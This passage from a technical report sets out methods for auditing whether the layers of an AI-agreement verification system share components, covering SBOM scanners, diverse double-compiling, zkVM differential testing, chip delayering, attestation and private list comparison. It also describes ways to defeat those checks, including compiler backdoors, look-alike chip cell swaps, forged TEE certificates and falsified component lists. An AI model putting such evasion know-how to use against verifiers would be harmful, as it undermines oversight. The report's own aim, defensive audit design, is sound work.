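All three scanners had the same SBOMs and the same statement but applied the statement differently. Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool looked for a statement about the application they were scanning and ignored one about lib1. Trivy looked for a statement about Log4j and applied it to every application that contained Log4j. A supplier's truthful statement about its own library could therefore hide a real flaw in someone else's product.

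In the second experiment, Rasheed and colleagues tested four scanners on an application containing a renamed copy of log4j-api, a Log4j library. They described the application in two SPDX and two CycloneDX SBOMs, and in each format only one SBOM noted where the copy came from. Three scanners reported a flaw, but only from the SPDX SBOM with the note. The fourth, CVE-Bin-Tool, never reported one, and no scanner used the note in CycloneDX. Because log4j-api does not contain the Log4Shell flaw, the experiment tested whether scanners recognise a renamed copy rather than whether they find dangerous code.

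These were small tests designed to expose problems, so they do not show how often scanners fail in practice. But both problems occur in real software. Rasheed and colleagues cite earlier work that found 419 vulnerable variants of one version of a Java library. They expect copying to become more common because AI coding tools tend to write code directly into a program instead of adding a dependency.

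An auditor could run several scanners on lists in both formats and investigate every disagreement. Even if no scanner reports anything, a renamed copy may still be there.

### Matching code against known libraries

An auditor can also search the product itself for known code. For a finished program, a tool compares the program file with a database of libraries and lists probable matches. This works because compiling, which translates source code into processor instructions, leaves error messages, tables of numbers and the general structure of each function, though it usually removes the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose.

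Some matches identify a library better than others. The AES encryption method uses a fixed table of 256 numbers, so finding the table shows that a program uses AES but not who wrote the code. An unusual error message is better evidence of a particular library. The search can miss a library if the compiler heavily rearranged the library's code, the database does not include the library, or the maker encrypted the firmware.

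Java programs are easier to search because their compiled code keeps most names. Rasheed and colleagues built a simple tool that looks for these names and adds any missing dependencies to an SBOM. It found Log4j in one of the three applications that used it without declaring it, and added no false link for the fourth application. It missed the other two because they used Log4j indirectly, leaving no direct reference in the compiled code.

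If the maker provides source code, an auditor can search it for copied text. OpenSourceMalware used this method to find unfixed copies of the Brotli decoder. Google's fix added an error code with a distinctive name, so a copy that doesn't contain that name probably lacks the fix. For projects that linked to a particular revision of Brotli instead of copying the code, OpenSourceMalware checked whether that revision included the fix.

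This search takes seconds, but it only checks copies that the auditor has already found. A copy fixed in a different way would appear unfixed, and a decoder translated into another programming language might not match. The search is still more reliable than the version label. One of the faulty packages in Bazel's registry had the version number 1.2.0.bcr.3, which looks newer than 1.2.0, but the suffix only counts changes to the packaging. OpenSourceMalware read the registry's changes and found that none modified the faulty decoder files.

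### Checking that the program came from the source code

A maker could show the auditor harmless source code but install a different program. Reproducible builds guard against this because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Two states could each build a network tap's firmware on their own computers and compare the result with the file on the device. If the files match, neither state has to trust the other's computers.

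Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons. The build may insert the current date, the name of a folder or a list of files in whatever order the computer read them. Developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch can suggest tampering. A match is strong evidence that the file came from the source code but, as with the xz archive, it does not show that the source code is safe.

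The compiler can also be compromised. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs. Whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts the code that does this into the copy, so the compiler's source code can look clean. If both states used this compiler, their builds would match and both would contain the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling, which he described most fully in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose the suspect compiler is a file A, and its makers claim they produced it by compiling source code S with the same compiler. The auditor also needs an unrelated compiler, T.

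1. The auditor compiles S with T, which gives a new compiler, X. Its file differs from A because T chooses different instructions, but it should translate programs in exactly the way S prescribes.
2. The auditor compiles S again, this time with X, which gives Y.
3. The auditor compares Y with A, bit for bit.

If A is a faithful build of S, A and Y both result from translating S by the rules in S, so they should be identical. If A contains a hidden backdoor, Y will lack it and the files will differ. The test fails only if T adds the same backdoor. T can have other faults as long as they do not affect this compilation. This makes the test practical between rivals, who could each supply a compiler.

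Wheeler proved mathematically that the method works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers. One was GCC, a large, widely used compiler. Another was a small compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted, and the test detected the corruption. Like a reproducible build, the test cannot find a backdoor that is openly present in S.

### Differential testing

An auditor who doesn't have the source code can still use differential testing, which needs only working products. The auditor gives the same inputs to several implementations of one specification and investigates any input on which they disagree.

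zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that does this for zkVMs. It generates programs and runs each one on several zkVMs, including SP1, OpenVM, RISC Zero and Pico. Most zkVMs imitate a processor that follows the RISC-V standard, a public set of basic instructions. For programs written directly in those instructions, the tool also compares the results with Spike, a simulator that serves as the reference for correct behaviour.

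The tool found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Three prevented a zkVM from proving a valid program. In the other four, the zkVM ran a program differently from the RISC-V standard, but a later step rejected the result, so none of the seven let a false proof through. Under an AI agreement, bugs that block valid proofs might still leave an honest prover unable to produce a required proof, and a dishonest prover could blame a missing proof on such a bug.

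When a program jumped to an address that the standard forbids, SP1, OpenVM and Pico all carried on instead of stopping with an error. An auditor who compared only these three would have seen no difference between them. zkSecurity noticed the mistake because Spike, the reference, did stop. If Spike had contained the same error, the test would not have revealed it.

The tool can also test whether a proof checker would accept a forgery. For SP1, OpenVM and RISC Zero, it changes a single value inside the proof generator and sends the resulting proof to an unmodified checker. A checker that accepts a false result has a serious flaw. As a trial, zkSecurity used this method to reproduce a known flaw in RISC Zero that let a prover forge what a program had read from memory.

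zkSecurity acknowledges that differential testing gives weaker guarantees than formal verification, but it can cover gaps in a formal proof. The companies Succinct and Nethermind had formally verified the core of a newer version of SP1. They proved that its rules would not accept a wrong result for the basic instructions, but not that every correct run could be proved. A bug of that second kind later turned up.

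The results could also help an auditor find shared code without seeing anyone's design. If two products return the same wrong answer to the same strange input, they may contain the same code. This isn't proof, since Knight and Leveson's students made identical mistakes while working separately. An arbitrary match, such as the same misspelled error message, would be stronger evidence than a shared mistake that many programmers might make.

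### Taking chips apart

For hardware, an auditor can dismantle a sample chip, though this destroys it. Technicians remove the chip's layers one by one, which is called delayering, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software then traces the transistors and wires in the pictures to recover the circuit. The auditor can compare this circuit with the maker's declared design or with another vendor's chip.

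In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested a simpler version that examines only a chip's logic cells, the small standard blocks that each perform one operation. They used four chips made with progressively finer manufacturing processes, labelled in nanometres (nm). One team created ten mismatches between each chip and its design file by adding or replacing cells. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells and used software to look for the mismatches.

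| Process | Logic cells | Mismatches found | False alarms | Time to take the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 mismatches. It also raised 517 false alarms among the chips' 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. All three misses were replaced cells in the 28 nm chip, where the pictures were noisier.

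In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same pictures with a better method and found every mismatch. But some cells that do different jobs look the same in the pictures, especially at 28 nm. In two simulated processors, replacing two or three such cells was enough to give every program full privileges, and the pictures would not have shown the change. Sharper pictures might not help, because the similarity comes mostly from the design of the cells. They recommend that chip designers avoid the look-alike cells, and expect that doing so would have little effect on a chip's size or speed.

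Both studies assume that the design file is trustworthy and that someone tampered with the chip during or after handover to the factory. Under an AI agreement, the designer might be working with the prover. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier would then have to check the design for backdoors as well as confirm that the chip matches it.

### Limits at modern chip sizes

The chips in these tests were far smaller than AI chips and used older technology. Advanced chips can hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. To show their smallest features, a microscope might need one pixel per nanometre, or a trillion pixels per square millimetre. At two millionths of a second per pixel, imaging one square millimetre of one layer would take 23 days. A large AI chip measures about 800 square millimetres,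 so a single microscope would need about 50 years to image one layer, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

Baker and colleagues suggest dividing up the work by removing a different number of layers from each of many identical chips and using many microscopes or electron beams at once. They also suggest photographing only the most important part, such as the root of trust. But the root of trust could be a decoy that the rest of the chip ignores, so the auditor would also have to trace its connections.

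X-rays may eventually let inspectors examine the chip without destroying it. The Paul Scherrer Institute used them to image a microchip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nm. Methods this precise currently need X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, so inspectors could not use them inside a data centre.

How many chips an auditor must examine depends on what they are looking for. If every chip of one model has the same licensed circuit, examining one chip is enough to find it. But tampering may affect only some chips. If 1% of the chips have a hidden change, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The auditor would have to destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one, and would still have to notice the change.

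After recovering a circuit, the auditor still has to match the shapes in the pictures to the maker's code. Baker and colleagues mention one option, similar to a reproducible build, in which the auditor reruns the maker's design tools on the code and compares the resulting layout with the pictures. But the tools may produce a different layout each time, and they can use between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design.

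Comparing two vendors' chips may be easier, since the auditor needs neither maker's code. Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to compare the wiring of two layouts, one of them recovered by microscope. If a supplier sold both vendors the same finished layout, the auditor could look for matching shapes. If it sold them code, each vendor's tools would have arranged the gates differently, and the auditor would have to compare how the gates connect.

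Firmware that the factory writes permanently into a chip can be checked in a similar way. This firmware runs first when the chip starts and normally reports on itself, so a malicious version could give a false report. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest photographing the memory that holds it. An auditor could also compare photographs from two brands of chip to see whether they use the same firmware.

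### Processors simple enough to inspect

Another solution is to use a processor that inspectors can understand completely. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser did this for nuclear disarmament in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements could reveal secrets about its design. So both the inspectors and the warhead's owner must trust a device that receives the measurements and displays only whether the object passed.

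Kütt and Glaser built a prototype for inspecting warheads around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that was used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Its designers could not have foreseen this use, so they had little reason to hide a backdoor for it. Both sides can also buy old chips from many sources.

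A processor as simple as the 6502 could probably record power readings, which arrive slowly and need little calculation. It could not keep up with the traffic between AI chips or repeat part of a training run. It would compute modern digital signatures slowly, although that may be acceptable for a device that reports once an hour. If every device used the 6502, it would become a shared part too, but both sides could examine it transistor by transistor.

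### Tying the list to the running software

A device could have an accurate SBOM and then run software the SBOM doesn't list. Attestation can show which program is running, but only as a hash. If the program is public, the verifier can calculate the expected hash. If it is secret, the verifier has to trust the maker's claim about what the hash stands for.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a way to check a secret program without revealing it. The maker sends its source code to two programs that run inside TEEs. One compiles the code and the other examines it. Each then issues a signed certificate, and the verifier combines these with the device's own attestation:

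- The build certificate confirms that source code with hash s produced a program with hash p.
- The audit certificate confirms that source code with hash s gave certain results when examined.
- The device's attestation confirms that it is running a program with hash p.

If the hashes agree, the verifier knows that the results apply to the program on the device. The verifier never sees the source code or the program itself, but must inspect the building and auditing programs, so these must be public. Imamura mentions several kinds of examination, including AI review. A tool that lists components could presumably run the same way, and the certificate would then contain an SBOM that the maker could not edit.

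So far, Imamura has built only the part that issues audit certificates. It runs a standard security scanner on a Python program inside an Intel TEE. The certificate is only as reliable as the examination, so a scanner that misses renamed libraries would produce a signed list that omits them. A maker could also run many examinations and show only the favourable results, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify in advance which examinations they require.

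The certificates also depend on the TEE. The TEE.fail attack can extract its signing keys with equipment that costs less than $1,000, and anyone with those keys could forge a certificate. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party to run the machines and suggests cloud companies. Under an AI agreement, some of those companies would be provers, so a cluster that both sides had secured might be a better place to run them. The verifier should also avoid using the same type of TEE for the certificates and for attestation by the AI chips. Otherwise, someone could use one flaw to falsify both the chips' reports and the lists meant to reveal what the devices share.

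Imamura warns that even a correct certificate does not cover libraries that the device supplies when the program starts. Someone could replace such a library without changing the program's hash. This is how the xz backdoor reached OpenSSH, whose own program file was unaltered. The device would have to attest to those libraries separately. Linux can already keep a protected log with the hash of each file it opens, and a verifier could compare the log with the SBOM. Some libraries load only when a program needs them, so the verifier would have to keep checking the log while the device was in use.

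## Comparing components across parties and grading their independence

Once an auditor has a reliable component list for each device, they must work out which parts could defeat several layers at once. Cloud companies have a similar problem when they keep copies of data on several servers, because all the servers may depend on the same network switch or power supply. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) presents a system that looks for such dependencies before anything fails. Its private mode, designed for companies that will not show each other their lists, makes it a useful starting point for an audit between rival states.

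### Independence-as-a-Service

Zhai's doctoral thesis, *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (2015), gives the fullest description of the system (INDaaS). It uses the example of a storm in Dublin that knocked out a power source and its backup generator. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region were both unavailable for many hours, so a customer who had rented from both for safety could have lost service from both.

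An INDaaS audit starts with a request that names the systems to compare and the kinds of component to consider. INDaaS then runs three existing tools on each server to work out network connections from traffic, list the hardware, and list software packages with their dependencies. It converts the results to a common format, in which a record might link the database on server 1 to the libraries it needs, libc6 and libsvn1. In the prototype, the person requesting the audit had to name the programs to examine by hand. A requester who forgot the program that sends a device's logs would miss every dependency that program introduces.

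INDaaS uses these records to build a fault graph, a diagram of how failures of single parts combine to stop the whole service. The top event, failure of the service, connects to the servers through an AND gate, because the service stops only if all of them fail. Each server has an OR gate below it, because a fault in its network, hardware or software is enough to stop it. If a server has two separate network paths, another AND gate joins them. For a verification system, the top event would be every layer missing a violation.

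INDaaS can find the minimal risk groups exactly by working upwards from individual components. At an OR gate, it collects the risk groups from all the branches. At an AND gate, it merges one risk group from each branch, in every possible combination. Finally, it deletes any group that contains a smaller one.

Suppose server 1 fails if part A or part B fails, and server 2 fails if B or C fails. Combining the two servers' risk groups gives {A, B}, {A, C}, {B} and {B, C}. Since B's failure alone makes both servers fail, the minimal risk groups are {B} and {A, C}.

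The number of combinations can multiply at every AND gate, so the exact method is slow on large graphs. INDaaS also offers random sampling, which is much faster. In each round it decides by a simulated coin toss whether each part fails, then follows the gates upwards to see whether the service does. If the service fails, INDaaS records the failed parts as a risk group. Sampling can miss groups or report ones that are too large. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, INDaaS records a shared switch together with a server's hardware in one round, although the switch alone would have stopped the service. An auditor could trim such a group by restoring its parts one at a time and checking whether the service still fails.

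INDaaS then ranks the groups by size, smallest first, or by probability. In this example, the service fails when B fails or when A and C both fail. If A, B and C fail independently 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the service fails 22.4% of the time. B has failed in 89% of those cases (0.2/0.224), and A and C have both failed in 13% (0.03/0.224). These add up to more than 100% because all three sometimes fail at once.

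Zhai suggests estimating these probabilities from how long equipment has been out of service. That would not work for hidden flaws, since a library with a backdoor can run for years without an outage. A verifier would probably have to rank groups by size, then judge which parts a prover could most easily attack.

### Results on real and simulated clouds

Zhai tested INDaaS on a model of a real data centre's network, looking for two racks of servers that could safely hold copies of the same data. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs had no unexpected common dependency, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking one of them. In a small laboratory cloud, INDaaS showed that the management software had put both copies of a storage service on the same physical server. Zhai then moved the copies to separate servers.

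On a simulated network of 4,176 devices, a million rounds of sampling found 92% of the minimal risk groups in 90 minutes. The exact method took 1,046 minutes to find them all. The missing 8% would matter more to a verifier than to a cloud company, because a prover could look for a group the audit had missed and exploit it. Treaty equipment should also change less often than a cloud, so a verifier could usually wait for the exact method to finish.

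Updates can introduce new common dependencies, so Zhai, Chen and colleagues designed a later system, CloudCanary, to audit a service after each update. *Check before You Change* describes how CloudCanary reuses earlier results for the unchanged parts of the fault graph and turns the rest into a logical formula for a specialised solver program. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) reports that an early version found the 20 most critical weaknesses in a system of 70,656 nodes in three minutes.

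Zhai and colleagues tested CloudCanary on 52 updates spread over a week in a simulated data centre. It took about five minutes per audit on average and finished every audit before the next update arrived, while the exact version of INDaaS finished only one in time. The two tools found the same risk groups whenever both finished.

They also ran CloudCanary on a record of more than 300 real updates from a major service provider. It reported over 50 risk groups in software services, over 30 in the network and over 10 in power supplies. The provider's operators confirmed all the network and power groups and 96% of the software ones. Despite their training in reliability, the operators had not known about more than half of the groups, some of which had already caused outages. One update, for example, had sent every login request to a single machine.

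This is good evidence that such audits find dependencies that experienced staff miss. But the provider owned the equipment and had no reason to hide anything from the audit. CloudCanary also cannot detect when its input is incomplete. If an operator does not know that two internet providers use the same undersea cable, the cable will not be in the fault graph.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

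INDaaS's private mode measures how much companies' component lists overlap without requiring any of them to reveal its list. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Zhai and colleagues illustrate it with three clouds:

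| Cloud | Internet provider | Power sources |
|---|---|---|
| A | Provider 1 | Source 1, source 2 |
| B | Provider 2 | Source 1, source 2 |
| C | Provider 2 | Source 3 |

Clouds A and B share two of four distinct items, so their similarity is 0.5. B and C share one of four, which gives 0.25. A and C share nothing and score 0, so they look like the best pair.

To calculate the score privately, the companies use a form of private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which parties learn what their lists have in common without revealing the rest. This form reveals only how many items match:

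1. Each company hashes every name on its list, encrypts each hash with its own secret key, shuffles the list and passes it to the next company.
2. The next company adds its own encryption, shuffles the list again and passes it on.
3. When every list has been through every company, they share the encrypted lists and count the matching entries.

The encryption has to give the same result whatever order the companies apply it in. One way is for each company to raise the entry to its own secret power and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose an entry is 5, the fixed number is 23, and the two companies' secret powers are 3 and 7. Applying 3 first turns 5 into 10, and applying 7 then turns 10 into 14. In the other order, 5 becomes 17 and then also 14. If both companies listed the same item, their entries therefore match after both encryptions, but the shuffling prevents either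 company from telling which of its items matched.

Hashing alone would not protect the lists, because anyone could hash the names of all known libraries and look for matches. *EsPRESSo* (De Cristofaro, Blundo and Gasti, 2012) had already presented an efficient two-party method with a proof of security. INDaaS extends the comparison to more parties.

Zhai tried the private mode on the software packages of four database systems. The scores ranged from 0.14 for MongoDB and CouchDB to 0.51 for Riak and MongoDB, so even the most different pair shared about a seventh of their combined packages. With three companies and 100,000 items per list, each company needed about 200 seconds of computing. Speed should therefore not be an obstacle for verification equipment.

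### Why a low score can mislead

The Jaccard similarity treats every component as equally important. Clouds B and C score half as high as A and B, yet losing their one internet provider would cut off both. The problem is worse with long lists. If a network tap and a power meter have 500 components each and share only the library that checks signatures, they score about 0.001. That pair is far more dangerous than two devices that share 10 harmless components out of 20 each, which score 0.33.

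Comparing three lists can also miss items that appear on only two, because it counts only those on all three. The hypothetical system with parts R, T, K and L would score 0, although flaws in certain pairs of its parts could defeat every layer.

For very long lists, INDaaS can estimate the score with MinHash, which compares a small sample chosen by hash functions. If two lists share one item out of 999, a sample made with 1,000 hash functions has about a 37% chance of containing no match. The sample may also reveal something about the lists. *On the Privacy of Sublinear-Communication Jaccard Index Estimation via Min-hash* shows that the estimate protects an honest party's list without added noise if the list is unpredictable enough. Component lists may not be, since many devices contain the same well-known libraries. For both reasons, a verifier should compare the full lists.

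The encrypted lists could also support a better measure than the Jaccard similarity. If each device has its own list, an auditor can see when the same encrypted entry is on the lists of the tap, the power meter and the AI chips. Using the encrypted entries as code names, the auditor could calculate the minimal risk groups without knowing what any part is. This extension is only a proposal, since INDaaS's private mode calculates only the similarity score. It would reveal somewhat more than a single score does, because an entry on every list, for instance, is probably a very common part such as the Linux kernel.

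### Using the method between rival states

Zhai assumes that companies follow the procedure and do not collude, but may try to learn more than they should from the messages they receive. Rival states would have stronger reasons to cheat than companies do.

A maker could omit a part from its component list to make its device look more independent. Zhai suggests using a Trusted Platform Module to attest that each company runs the correct comparison program. But that program can still receive a false list, and the module might contain the flawed reference code that reached many vendors.

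Zhai also suggests that companies sign and keep the lists they used, so that an authority with special access can check some of them later, as a tax agency does. No such authority has power over two rival states, so they would need a joint team or a neutral laboratory to examine sample devices with the methods already described for checking a declared list. The inspectors would have to search for unlisted parts, because confirming the listed ones would not reveal an omission. If a maker had falsified the lists for 2 of its 20 device models and inspectors examined 5 models at random, they would have a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two.

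A state could also use a false list to spy. If it listed only one part, it would learn from the result whether the other side's device contained that part. Each side should therefore file a hash of its list before the comparison, so that it cannot change the list afterwards, and the agreement should limit how often anyone can repeat the comparison.

The method finds a match only if both sides write an item's name identically, since even a different capital letter changes the hash. INDaaS identifies software by its standard name and version number, so Brotli 1.1.0 and Brotli 1.2.0 would count as different parts, although both had the same flaw. The two sides could list each part several times, for example by project, by version and by the hash of each source file. Matching by project would raise some false alarms, as it did in Google's first count of Log4j packages. Circuit designs would be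 harder to match because their makers often rename or modify them, and the states would first have to agree on a common register of names.

Comparing components can help a prover attack the verifier's device. A prover that learns a part is shared knows where to search for flaws. Even the number of matches could help. If 50 of the prover's 60 parts are also in the verifier's device, most flaws the prover finds in its own equipment may be exploitable in both.

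Having the prover decrypt first could limit this risk. To identify a shared part, the prover would remove its encryption from that one entry, and the verifier would then remove its own in private. Only the verifier would learn the part's name, and it could replace the part in its own device without revealing which one it was. The prover would still learn that at least one part had matched.

A flaw in the comparison software could leak both lists or hide an overlap. Each state could write its own program from a public specification and run it on a computer with no network connection. Both could also add the same agreed set of dummy items to their lists, so that fewer matches than dummy items would reveal a fault. This would not catch a program that hid only certain real items, so the states should also compare the two programs' results on test lists.

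The encryption also has to stay secure for years, because either state could keep the encrypted lists and try to break them later. Zhai's prototype used 1,024-bit keys and the MD5 hash function, both too weak for this purpose today. A treaty version would need stronger methods, preferably ones that could withstand quantum computers.

### Grading independence

Risk groups show which parts are shared, but a check can also fail because the prover controls the inspector or can alter the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade all three weaknesses from 0 to 3. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents:

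| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools, safety filters and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation paid by the audited party | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records, with fingerprints held by an outside witness |
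| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route for the data | Records produced in attested hardware or backed by a cryptographic proof |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because an adversary needs only one weak point. If either side withholds information about its components, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise this rule as "unknown is not independent". In an AI agreement, the rule would give secretive manufacturers a reason to take part in a private comparison.

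Suppose a verifying state uses an AI model to analyse traffic from a network tap. The state appoints and pays its own inspectors and has access under the treaty, which would earn roughly a 3 for control. The tap signs its records and an outside witness holds their fingerprints, which earns a 2 for evidence. But the analysis runs on the same inference server and GPU kernels as the prover's models, which earns a 1 for shared components. The overall grade is therefore also 1, and stronger signatures would not raise it. The scale covers only what an auditor shares with the system under audit, so an auditor would also have to compare the layers with each other.

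The overall grade is a rough guide. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an audit with three grades of 2 has a higher overall grade than one with grades of 1, 3 and 3, but it catches 45.8% of the faults it is worst at catching, compared with 51.6% for the other audit. These percentages depend on assumed values, but they are a good reason to publish all three grades.

Ghanem and Al-Bander know of one outside use of the scale, by a company called Certisyn that graded its own public records. They note that self-grading merits a 0 for control, but the exercise exposed a gap in the scale. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. A signed record of half a file can still mislead even though it is genuine, so they now ask that every important record include whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it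 left out. A network tap that drops data when traffic is heavy would need to report that loss too.

### An audit procedure

The steps below combine these methods into one audit of an AI verification system. Nobody has carried out the whole procedure, but researchers have tried several of the steps elsewhere.

| Step | What the auditor does | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope | Name the rule, the layers and every supporting system, including clusters, build tools and the people who control key projects. State whether failure means a missed violation or a leaked secret. | Tried for cloud hardware and software; proposed for build tools and people |
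| 2. Agree on names | Set up a register of identifiers for code, circuits, algorithms and papers. | Tried for software packages and network routers; proposed for the rest |
| 3. Lock the lists | Have each maker sign its lists and file their hashes. | Proposed |
| 4. Check samples | Choose devices at random and search them for unlisted parts. | Tried on separate programs and chips, but not on treaty equipment |
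| 5. Compare the lists | Encrypt one list per device and look for matching entries. | Tried in a laboratory for similarity scores; proposed for entries used as code names |
| 6. Find the risk groups | Build the fault graph and calculate the minimal risk groups exactly. | Tried on simulated and commercial clouds |
| 7. Identify dangerous parts | Decrypt only the entries in the smallest groups. | Proposed |
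| 8. Make changes | Replace or separate those parts, then calculate the risk groups again. | Tried on simulated clouds, by moving copies of a service between servers |
| 9. Grade each layer | Publish the grades for control, shared components and evidence. | Tried once, by a company grading itself |
| 10. Test the layers together | Stage violations and record which of at least three layers miss each one. | Proposed |
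| 11. Repeat after updates | Compare the new lists and recalculate whatever changed. | Tried on simulated and real cloud updates |

Makers must lock their lists before they know which devices the inspectors will choose, or they could correct only the lists for those devices. The auditor should also calculate the risk groups before decrypting anything, so that harmless overlaps stay secret.

In step 8, the auditor should check each replacement for leaks as well as missed violations, especially in devices that handle model weights.

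Repeating the audit will take longer than CloudCanary's five minutes because, although a computer can recalculate risk groups quickly, inspectors may need days or longer to examine new firmware or a new chip. For an urgent fix, the verifier could compare the new list immediately and update only one layer until the inspectors have finished. A newly published flaw or a change in who controls a library should also trigger a new audit, even if no device has changed.
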